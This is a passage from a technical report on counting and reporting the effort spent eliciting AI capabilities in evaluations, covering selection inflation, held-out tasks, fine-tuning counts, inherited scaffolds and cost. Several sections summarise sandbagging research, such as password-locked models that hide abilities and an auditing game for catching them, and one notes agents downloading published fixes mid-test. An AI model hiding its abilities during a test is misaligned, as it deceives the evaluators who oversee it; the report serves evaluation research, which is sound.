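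More rounds can find a better setup, but they also make it more likely that the best score is high by chance. Suppose an elicitor writes 20 equally good prompts, and the model would solve 50% of all tasks of this kind with any of them. If the elicitor scores each prompt on 100 tasks, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring prompt will therefore score about 59%, which is 9 points above its true success rate.

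The inflation is smaller if the prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. When all 20 face the same 100 tasks, an unusually easy set raises every score together and favours none of them. The expected inflation is then about

*c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) × √(1 − *ρ*)

where *p* is the true success rate, *n* the number of tasks, *ρ* the correlation between two variants' results on the same task, and *c* the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are variants.

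*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of similarity among 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. Two prompts for the same language model could produce more similar results than this, or less similar ones if the model's answers vary a lot between runs.

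| Equally good variants | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 5.9 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 7.9 points |
| 5,000 | 18.4 points | 11.6 points |

In practice, variants are rarely equally good, so the winner's lead is usually partly real and partly luck. If the 20 prompts' true success rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, and their errors were independent, the winner would score about 13 points higher than the average prompt, but only half of that lead would be real.

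Readers can't correct for any of this unless they know how many variants there were. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. The best of 27 equally good variants would on average score about two standard errors too high. The paper recommends that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. The equivalent in elicitation is to report the development scores of discarded setups. AISI has its researchers share negative results as well as positive ones, mainly to avoid duplicated work.

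### When each round builds on the last

The table assumes that the elicitor wrote all the variants before seeing any scores. If each round uses the results of the previous one, the inflation can grow much faster. For *k* variants and *n* tasks, Mania and colleagues put the inflation on the order of √(log *k* / *n*) when the variants are fixed in advance, and up to √(*k* / *n*) when they are not. Going from 20 variants to 2,000 multiplies the first by about 1.6 and the second by 10. The number of rounds therefore matters separately from the number of variants.

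Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how much reusing held-out data can inflate a score. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, and held out half of them. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out half, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An elicitor who combines every instruction that slightly raises a held-out score into one prompt does much the same thing.

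Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. If a result on the development data is close to the held-out result, the program only confirms it. Otherwise, the program gives the held-out result with random noise added, which uses up part of the analyst's limited allowance. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in their experiment, but it needs a lot of data. The simplest condition in their proof requires at least 1,900 held-out examples to keep the error on one question within 5 points with 95% confidence, and few sets of agent tasks are that large.

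The Ladder is easier to copy. Blum and Hardt (2015) designed it for machine learning competitions, where participants submit many entries and see a score for each. It releases a new score only if the entry beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In one version, the improvement must exceed *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the two entries and *n* is the number of tasks. Suppose a new prompt solves 8 tasks out of 100 that the old one failed, and fails 4 that the old one solved. The gain is 4 points and the threshold is about 3.5, so the Ladder releases the new score. If the new prompt had gained only 7 tasks and still lost 4, the gain of 3 points would have been below the threshold of about 3.3.

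For elicitation, the drawback of this rule is that it rejects small but real improvements. A change that truly raises the score by 2 points, and alters the outcome of about 12 tasks in 100, would fail the test about two times in three. Five such changes together could add 10 points. It seems better to be lenient on development tasks, where an elicitor can also judge a change by reading transcripts, and to keep the strict rule whenever someone looks at held-out scores.

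In practice, the inflation is often far below the worst case. When Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 entries to a photo-rating competition, the leading entries' public scores were no better than their scores on hidden data. They suggest that people who only check whether a new entry scores well above their previous best are already, in effect, following the Ladder. Searches by AI agents may be more prone to inflation. *EMHO* (2026) improved scaffolds for agents that navigate and handle objects. In several runs, later rounds held or raised the score on the tasks used in the search, while the held-out score levelled off or fell. The resulting scaffolds still beat the original on held-out tasks, so part of the improvement was real.

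### Reporting the best score for each number of trials

Machine learning researchers had a similar problem with hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training a model. A method could look better only because its inventors had tried more settings. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed replacing the single score with a curve that shows the expected best result after one trial, two trials and so on. Researchers can calculate the curve from trials they have already run.

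Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original formula gives values that are too low on average, and supplied an unbiased one. With *B* trials whose scores, from lowest to highest, are *v*₁ to *v*_B, the expected best of *n* is the sum over *j* of

*v*_j × C(*j* − 1, *n* − 1) / C(*B*, *n*)

This is the average of the highest score over every choice of *n* trials. If five variants score 30, 34, 36, 40 and 50, the expected best is 38 for one trial, 42.6 for two and 45.6 for three. For all five it is 50, whereas the original formula gives 46.4. When every score is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the one for pass@k.

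On these curves, the method that looks best can change with the number of trials. On one text classification task, a simple statistical method beat a neural network with up to 10 trials, and the network won with more. Dodge and colleagues also estimated that matching one paper's published result would take 55 random trials and 18 days on a graphics processor, effort that the paper had not reported. Of 50 conference papers from 2018 that they checked, only 10% gave the number of trials.

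Dodge and colleagues point out that when two methods have unequal budgets and the one with the smaller budget wins, giving it more trials would not change the ranking. If the method with the larger budget wins, the budget may be the reason. The same reasoning applies to a model that scores higher after 5 rounds of elicitation than another does after 50. The count is only a rough guide because, as Dodge and colleagues also note, past experience may already have narrowed the search for one of the methods.

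The curve doesn't transfer directly to elicitation. It assumes independent random trials, whereas each round of elicitation usually builds on earlier ones. If the scores come from the development set, the curve also includes gains from selecting prompts that scored well by luck. For the 20 equally good prompts above, it would rise from 50% to 59% without any real improvement.

Another option is to plot the held-out score of whichever variant leads on the development set after each round. *MemoHarness* (2026) plots held-out scores at six points in a search for better scaffolds. On two of its three benchmarks, an earlier scaffold did better on the held-out tasks than the final one, which the search had chosen by its validation score. Reporting the final scaffold's lower score was correct, because choosing the scaffold with the highest held-out score would have turned the held-out tasks into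 development tasks.

Even a curve of this kind describes only one search. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) ran automatic scaffold improvement three times on each of three benchmarks, and the gain varied between runs. The average gain also shrank as the number of attempts per task rose to 64 or 128, so extra attempts with the old scaffold could have produced some of the improvement that came from the rounds.

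### Splitting the tasks three ways

NAAIMES calls tuning on the same data that supplies the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its guidance, which also contains other requests for disclosure, recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 items | Trying things by hand and reading the model's answers |
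| Tuning | 70–80% of items | Comparing prompts, settings and other changes |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of items | The final score, once tuning is complete |

In this report's terms, the first two sets are development tasks and the third is held out. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and NAAIMES notes that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. The guidance covers automated question-and-answer tests, which often have hundreds of items that are cheap to run. It leaves agent tests to other documents, although it says many of its practices apply to those tests too.

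Splitting a small set of long tasks leaves few for the final score, which makes that score imprecise. Of 40 tasks, a team might use 4 for exploration, 28 for tuning and 8 for the final score. At a true success rate of 50%, a score from 8 tasks has a standard error of 18 points, compared with 8 points for all 40. If the team instead used all 40 tasks both to choose among 20 equally good variants and to report the result, and the variants' scores had a correlation of 0.6, the reported score would be about 9 points too high on average. Its typical error, including chance, would be about 11 points. The held-out score would usually be further from the truth than this inflated score.

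Experts disagree about whether the benefits of holding tasks back outweigh this drawback. The main advantage is that the held-out score is as likely to be too low as too high, and a reader can calculate its uncertainty without knowing how many variants the team tried. That matters most when comparing two models, since inflation favours whichever one had more rounds. When the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an inflated score is at least a cautious error, because it overstates the ability.

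Running each of the 8 tasks ten times would reduce the effect of luck on each task's result, but the team would still have sampled only 8 tasks. It would gain more by tuning on other material, such as older public tasks, and keeping all 40 for the final score. The new tasks may then cause failures that never appeared on the old ones. METR's rule of repairing spurious failures on the test set, but not real ones, partly addresses this risk.

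Some tests are too large to divide into development and held-out tasks. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, is a single task. A team that changes its scaffold after watching a model fail on it is using it as a development task, and would need a second simulated network to get a held-out score.

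## Fine-tuning examples and training runs

Unlike rewriting prompts and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the elicitor collects demonstrations, each pairing a task with a good answer, and a training program adjusts the parameters to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers use both methods before release, but only training done for the evaluation counts as the elicitor's effort.

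Teams can count this work in at least six units:

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Different demonstrations | Their length, quality and origin |
| Training tokens | The amount of text the model trains on | Whether the text is any good |
| Passes over the data (epochs) | How often the model trains on each example | How many examples there are |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations, or hours on a graphics processor (GPU-hours) | Work on the data |
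| Reinforcement-learning attempts | Graded attempts during training | How many succeeded |
| Hyperparameter trials | Runs with different training settings | How the team chose the settings |

Suppose one team copies 1,000 answers from a public multiple-choice test, and another pays programmers to write 1,000 full solutions to hard problems, each taking three hours.

| | Copied answers | Expert solutions |
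|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens in the answers | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Hours of human work | 1 | 3,000 |

Both teams could truthfully report fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. A token count would distinguish the two datasets, but it would be the same for the expert solutions as for 1,000 equally long ones that another AI model wrote in an hour.

### How few examples can restore a hidden ability

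In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples it takes to recover a deliberately hidden ability. They trained open models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned these password-locked models without the password and compared the results with the scores the locked models got when given the password.

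On programming and mathematics problems, one good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 did little better than four. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, restoring most of it took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

When Greenblatt and colleagues used fewer than 256 demonstrations, they repeated them until the model had trained on 256, 512 or 1,024 in total, and kept whichever length gave the best result. The model therefore trained on a single demonstration at least 256 times, and on each of 16 demonstrations at least 16 times, so training on one demonstration could take as many steps as training on 16.

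The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their unlocked scores, no matter how many demonstrations they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

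Correct demonstrations can still be poor training examples for a particular model. On a bug-explanation task, training a locked model on good reference answers never restored its full performance, but training it on answers from an unlocked version of the same model did. The locked model probably could not imitate the reference answers well. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises a related worry, that models may do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating people. An expert's credentials therefore don't guarantee that their solutions will be good training examples.

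Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write a good answer but a grader can recognise one. In one version, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total, and trained on the best 64 from each round. Reinforcement learning restored most of the hidden performance on programming and bug explanations. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics and so produced few correct solutions to learn from. With a 5% success rate, the first round would contain about 32 correct attempts, but with a rate of one in 10,000 it would probably contain none, and the model would train on 64 failures. A report that gives the number of attempts therefore also needs to give the starting success rate.

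These experiments probably make fine-tuning look easier than it would be with a naturally hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong answers into the models, which may have made those answers unusually easy to elicit. When they trained toy models to hide an ability from the start, instead of adding the lock afterwards, recovering it took two to four times as many examples.

### When time is the limit

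*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that AISI ran with two partners. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to find the ones that sandbagged, meaning that they hid an ability during a test. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged on at least one test. In the phase that allowed fine-tuning, the second team had 80 person-hours and could use up to 16 demonstrations.

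The team used one demonstration per test and trained on it many times. This exposed Cedar, whose scores rose above those its password unlocked. Oak sandbagged only on InterCode-CTF, whose security tasks require tools, and the team missed it because they ran out of time to set up training for such tasks. A later check found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points, so the team didn't need more examples, though more hours might have helped.

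Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, usually improved on several tests after training on one of them. Oak showed almost no such transfer, so training it on a thousand examples from the wrong task might have revealed nothing.

Fine-tuning also raised scores where no capability had been hidden. Oak's password accounted for only 13 of those 35 points, and one honest model gained 10 points on a science test. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always replied the same way, so the single demonstration taught them a winning sequence.

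### Counting bits instead of examples

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs from its examples, partly to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. Before the model trains on an example, the program records the probability *p* that the model gives to the correct answer. The cost of that answer is −log₂ *p* bits, so an unlikely answer costs more. For *n* examples with costs *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the measure is

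excess description length = (*b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ) − *n* × *t*

where *t* is the average cost of a new answer after all the training. If four answers cost 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits, and new answers then cost 0.5 bits on average, the model has absorbed 5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3 bits. A thousand random answers would give a figure near zero, because nothing the model learned from them helps with new questions.

A team can calculate this measure from its training log and a held-out test. Unlike a count of examples, it separates informative examples from useless ones. But it measures what the model gained, not what the team put in. An expert could work for a week on a solution and add almost no bits because the model already assigned it a high probability. Donoway and colleagues argue that the measure grows differently with more data when the model already has the ability than when training has to supply it. Their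 evidence comes from theory and toy models, so evaluators can't yet use a real training run to tell the two cases apart with much confidence.

### Repeated runs and uncounted examples

Two runs with the same number of examples can give very different results. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prompted models to answer questions wrongly and then fine-tuned them on a few correct answers. The table gives two models' accuracy on MMLU, with the standard deviation over five runs.

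| Demonstrations | Qwen3-32B | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 64% ± 19 | 68% ± 9 |
| 8 | 66% ± 13 | 70% ± 2 |
| 16 | 74% ± 2 | 68% ± 3 |

Going from 4 to 16 demonstrations added about 10 points for Qwen and nothing for Mistral, but it made both models' results more consistent. A team that fine-tuned Qwen only once, on four demonstrations, could easily have recovered less than half of the hidden performance and concluded that little performance was hidden. With so few examples, the number of runs matters as much as the number of demonstrations.

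Reporting "four demonstrations" also leaves out other data used to choose settings. Niyigaba and colleagues chose each method's settings using 400 MMLU questions, which an evaluator with only four tasks with checked answers could not have done. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues chose the length of training by its results on test problems, and Taylor and colleagues kept whichever pass gave the largest gain on the evaluation. Making these choices based on final test results also inflates the score, as it does with prompts, and may account for some of the gains in honest models.

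Fine-tuning does not always elicit more than prompting. On two password-locked Mistral models, Niyigaba and colleagues got 28% and 18% by fine-tuning all the parameters, but 58% and 51% by putting five worked examples in the prompt, with no training. Their own method, which trains only a small, selected part of the model, gave 52% on both.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI fine-tuned it to estimate the most harm a capable attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, data from the relevant fields and a GPU budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. That figure describes the assumed attacker's budget, not OpenAI's spending.

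The computer security training used reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. A separate benchmark was used to decide when to stop, and professional-level challenges were used for the final score. That score rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below OpenAI's o3 score. In biology, the model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field.

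The security result is hard to interpret from the number of challenges (264) alone, because a model can attempt each challenge any number of times in reinforcement learning. The content of the challenges also matters, because most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw were general ones, such as poor time management and trouble with tools, which more security challenges might not fix. They acknowledge that their data were fairly small in scale and did not cover all the relevant skills, and that simple scaffolds may also have held the model back. The test is therefore better evidence about this training effort than about the worst case.

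OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models it compared with gpt-oss, and says that this understates the worst those models could do. The unequal effort makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk beyond what existing models posed.

### Training compute can be the smallest cost

Training compute is a convenient unit because computers log it automatically, but it can be a tiny part of the effort. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, give the example of SkyRL-SQL, a model trained to write database queries. The training run cost $360 in compute. They estimate that its 600 high-quality annotations cost about $60,000, 167 times as much.

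That estimate is based on $100 per annotation. At $10 each, the data would still cost about 17 times as much as the compute, and at 60 cents each the two would cost the same. The $360 covers only the final run. Fifty runs of the same size would cost $18,000, which is still less than a third of the estimated data cost. That figure excludes the time people spent planning the runs and studying the results.

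Compute can be the largest cost when the data are nearly free. Greenblatt and colleagues took their demonstrations from GPT-4 and existing datasets, and made about 4,000 training runs, which used about 4,000 GPU-hours. The main experiments used only about 600 of those hours, and on most tasks testing the trained models took more computation than training them. Compute can also be the largest cost in reinforcement learning on existing tasks. A team that spent $1 million on compute for 264 ready-made challenges would spend almost $4,000 per challenge.

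A compute figure is therefore most informative when preparing the data took little work or the report describes that work separately. Otherwise, a team that spent months on expert data and ran one small training run would appear to have tried less hard than a team that trained for weeks on poor examples.

### What an example count needs beside it

To interpret an example count, a reader needs to know who or what wrote the answers, who checked them, how long they are and how closely the tasks match those in the final test. The report should also give the number of passes through the data, the number of runs and settings tried, and the rule for choosing among them. If the team used other tasks with known answers to make that choice, the count should include them under a separate heading. For reinforcement learning, the report should also give the number of different tasks, the number of attempts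 at each and the success rate before training.

It also helps to repeat the training with different amounts of data, for example 4, 16, 64 and 256 demonstrations, and to report the average score and its spread at each size. If the score is still rising at 256, the team has reason to collect more. If it has levelled off, the demonstrations themselves may be limiting it. The models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained on Llama 7B's answers stopped short of their full ability, and only better demonstrations could have revealed the rest. A team could therefore try a few examples from a different source before collecting another thousand of the same kind.

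## Effort inherited from developers, public tools and earlier work

Suppose Team A spends one eight-hour day connecting a mature public scaffold to a set of tasks, and the model solves 60% of them. Team B spends a month, or 160 person-hours, building its own scaffold for the same model and gets 50%. Team B logged twenty times as many hours, but Team A's scaffold may have taken its makers years, and Team A's log includes none of that time. The makers' work is inherited effort, meaning earlier work that an elicitor uses but did not do for this evaluation.

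### What evaluators inherit

Starace (2026), an independent researcher, relied heavily on other people's work for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which compares three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, across 5,907 completed runs. The models' developers had already post-trained them to follow instructions and use tools. AISI's Inspect software ran the tasks, and a companion package supplied a ready-made ReAct agent, its prompt and GAIA's official scorer. Starace wrote the other two scaffolds, but modelled one loosely on METR's Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them.

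The ready-made agent used a web browser tool, whereas Starace's own scaffolds used web search. With Claude Opus 4.7, the ready-made agent did worst on the harder questions, 28 points behind the best scaffold once Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. Some of that gap may come from the difference in tools.

Other evaluators start from commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, or from scaffolds that earlier researchers wrote for a particular benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) mostly used these benchmark-specific scaffolds. One of them, CORE-Agent, has prompts written for the tasks in CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers.

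The model may also find known solutions during the test. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the agents had web access, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials they downloaded the published fix for the bug they were meant to repair. The testers discarded those runs and cut off network access. A downloaded answer, unlike a good scaffold, makes the score weaker evidence of what the model can do.

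Teams also inherit effort from their own earlier projects. METR first built Triframe for o1-preview and later used it with GPT-5, so the hours spent building it can't be attributed to a single evaluation. Starace notes that for its original time-horizon paper, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did lighter elicitation for the rest. The other models may have benefited from that tuning, even though it wasn't aimed at them.

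### Post-training compared with a year of scaffold work

In March 2024, METR published a study that measured the gain from a developer's post-training separately from the gain from METR's own work. Few studies have made this comparison so directly, though the models are long obsolete. METR used 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming, computer security and research questions, and left out tasks it had already used to develop its agents. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens.

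METR first ran three versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which could run Bash and Python commands and little else. It then kept the newest version and improved the scaffold in stages. The most elaborate scaffold had more tools and generated eight possible actions at every step, and a reward model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one.

| GPT-4 version | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
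|---|---|---|
| Base model, before post-training | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | All tools and reward model | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added about 26 points before rounding, roughly as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's scaffold versions roughly followed a year of its development work, but its improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

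The study's results don't justify crediting three quarters of the total gain to OpenAI and one quarter to METR, because METR tried its better scaffolds only on models that already had post-training. The scaffolds might have added almost nothing to the base model, since a model has to follow instructions before extra tools are much use to it. METR also spent only a day or two improving the base model's prompt and thought more work would probably have raised the 5%, which would have made OpenAI's contribution look smaller. The study also doesn't give the hours or money OpenAI spent on post-training, so it compares gains rather than effort.

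METR also tried two public agents, an August 2023 release of AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. The LangChain agent performed very poorly until METR added the basic scaffold's handling of long outputs and commands that ran too long. A team that downloaded either agent would have inherited a good deal of development work but scored lower than with the basic scaffold.

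### Whether commercial scaffolds beat a simple loop

Two years later, many people expected Claude Code and Codex to do much better than anything an evaluator would build. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* at first called METR's scaffold "almost certainly worse". The post was corrected after a reader pointed out that METR had already tested both products.

In that February 2026 comparison, METR found no significant advantage for either product. With GPT-5, the evidence leaned towards METR's own Triframe over Codex. Earlier tests with other Anthropic and OpenAI models had also shown no major improvement.

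Some of the failures came from the way METR set up the comparison. METR took ready-made versions of both products from an open collection, then added retries for requests that timed out and messages about the remaining tokens. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. GPT-5 also often ended its runs in Codex by offering to do more, although there was no user. METR thought that better prompting could moderately improve both products and that GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might suit Codex better than GPT-5 did.

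A different benchmark gave a very different result. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports what happened when the security researcher Nicholas Carlini replaced CORE-Agent with a scaffold that used Claude Code:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

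According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, these are single runs. The percentages are out of 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's drop is only four tasks and could be chance. Opus 4.5's rise of 16 tasks is much harder to attribute to chance. Corrected grading later raised its score from 78% to 95%, so that gain did not come from the scaffold.

Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had started to hold stronger models back. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust both together, which no outside team can do. Their data can't show whether this explains the results, but if it does, an evaluator who uses Claude with a different scaffold gets only part of the benefit of the developer's work.

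On software repair tasks, the results look more like METR's. With Claude Opus 5.5, *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that Claude Code scored about 2 points higher than each of two open scaffolds, with 90% intervals from about 0 to 4. It also ran Opus 5 on 45 hard tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code, and the result was within one task of the current release's. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models in three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

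So the hours that went into a scaffold predict the score poorly. A year of releases can make no visible difference on one benchmark, while switching products can nearly double the score on another. An evaluator has to try more than one scaffold to find out whether the choice matters. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff now try several, including Claude Code and Codex, on a small development set before they run the test set.

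### Three ways to count the same work

The answer for Team A and Team B depends on which cost is meant, a difficulty accountants would recognise. Marginal cost is what the team itself added. Historical cost is everything anyone has spent on the setup, and replacement cost is what a newcomer would have to spend today to get the same setup working.

Suppose Team A's public scaffold took 20,000 hours to build and the free testing software both teams used took another 10,000. Suppose also that a newcomer could connect any public scaffold in a day, as Team A did, but would need as long as Team B did to build a scaffold like Team B's from scratch. The table leaves out the model's training, which is the same for both teams.

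| Person-hours | Team A | Team B, scaffold kept private | Team B, scaffold published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | 8 | 160 | 160 |
| Historical cost | 30,008 | 10,160 | 10,160 |
| Replacement cost | 8 | 160 | 8 |

Managers can use marginal cost to see how much staff time an evaluation took. Readers can also use it to judge roughly how much the team adapted its setup to the model. Team A, for example, can't have read many transcripts or fixed many failures in eight hours. But marginal cost doesn't measure how good the starting point was, which is why it ranks the teams in the opposite order from their scores.

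The total past work behind a setup is nearly impossible to establish. The makers of a scaffold may not have logged their hours, and they may have spent much of their time on things that don't affect a test, such as the appearance of a terminal window. The total can also be counted more than once. If a scaffold took 20,000 hours to build and a thousand teams each report those hours, their reports will add up to 20 million hours, though only 20,000 were worked. Economists face the same problem when they value open-source software. *questioning the value of open source software* quotes an estimate by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou that rewriting the most widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to rewrite each package it uses, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much.

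Replacement cost matters most when the concern is misuse, because an attacker can download the same tools as the evaluator. Anyone can reach Team A's 60% with a day's work. Team B's lower score is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve, even though Team B worked much longer.

Publishing the scaffold cuts its replacement cost from 160 hours to 8, because copying a program takes almost no time and only the work of connecting it remains. The historical cost stays the same. This drop can happen quickly. The CORE-Bench leaderboard offers Carlini's programs for download, so a newcomer doesn't have to work out how to connect Claude Code to the benchmark. Secrecy may not keep the replacement cost high for long. Gundlach and colleagues mention that Claude Code's scaffolding leaked by accident in March 2026.

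A public release doesn't always remove the replacement cost. In METR's 2024 study, a newcomer could copy the basic scaffold, whose code METR had published, but anyone without the reward model would have had to collect thousands of ratings to train another. Replacement cost can also rise again when a product changes. *Claw-Eval* (2026) avoids commercial scaffolds partly on the grounds that nobody can reproduce a score once the product updates. This slightly overstates the problem, since a year-old release of Claude Code still ran, but a company can withdraw old releases at any time. A replacement cost therefore needs a date and a statement of what the newcomer is assumed to have.

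For most evaluations, it seems best to report the hours the team itself added and to estimate separately the effort needed to recreate what it inherited. The team can name the exact version of everything it inherited and describe its own changes, instead of guessing how much effort the inherited work originally took. Readers can then at least obtain the same starting point.

### When others have already tuned on the benchmark

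If the makers of Team A's scaffold spent a year improving it on the same public benchmark, the tasks had already served as development tasks and were not held out, even though Team A did not look at them before its final run. In that case, Team A inherited the makers' rounds of improvement, and its score is inflated by an unknown amount.

Gains from automatically searching for a better scaffold may mostly disappear on new tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) used 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to improve scaffolds, 10 more to pick the best version, and the remaining 34 to test it. Compared with the original scaffold, the test score rose by 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same for GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

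Holding out part of the same benchmark doesn't always expose the problem. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes searches in which a stronger model rewrote the scaffold for a weaker one, adding benchmark-specific knowledge. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the new scaffolds did almost perfectly even on task types the search had never used. A team that inherited such a scaffold would see a large held-out gain, though the weaker model might be no better at anything outside ALFWorld.

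Evidence from older benchmarks is more reassuring. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that the field had reused for years. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 test sets and 11–14% on the new ImageNet ones, but mostly because the new images differed from the old ones. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) adds that improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones.

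It is unclear how far this applies to agents. The image benchmarks have thousands of test images, whereas CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks. A scaffold can also contain written instructions for a particular kind of task. Gundlach and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the specialist scaffolds in their data may be overfit to their benchmarks.

An evaluator can check whether an inherited scaffold's advantage is specific to a public benchmark by running that scaffold and a minimal one on both the benchmark and a set of new tasks. Suppose the inherited scaffold leads by 70% to 60% on the public tasks but only by 58% to 56% on the new ones. Both scores fell, perhaps because the new tasks are harder, but the lead shrank from 10 points to 2. Most of the advantage is then specific to the benchmark, unless the new tasks require different skills or the lead shrank by chance.

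The new tasks have to be prepared before they are needed. CORE-Bench had prepared a second set of papers, kept the selection secret, and planned to use it once an agent passed 80%. Opus 4.5's corrected score of 95% met that condition. The second set protects against scaffolds tuned to the old tasks, but because the papers are public, it doesn't protect against a model that was trained on them.

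## Money as a common unit

A team can't add hours to tokens or to fine-tuning examples, but it pays for all of them, so it can add up the payments:

total cost = hours × wage + tokens × price per token + rented hardware + data + a share of tools

The wage is what an hour of staff time costs the employer. New input, cached input and output tokens have different prices, so the token term is the sum of three terms. Rented hardware is mostly graphics processors for fine-tuning or running open models. Data means demonstrations or expert answers that the team bought. The last term covers things the team can reuse after the evaluation. If a team spent $50,000 on a scaffold and expects to use it in ten evaluations, it assigns $5,000 to each, though the number of evaluations is a guess.

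In another example, two different teams, A and B, both pay $120 an hour for staff and an average of $4 per million tokens, and buy nothing else.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 300 | 40 |
| Tokens | 0.5 billion | 8 billion |
| Cost of staff time | $36,000 | $4,800 |
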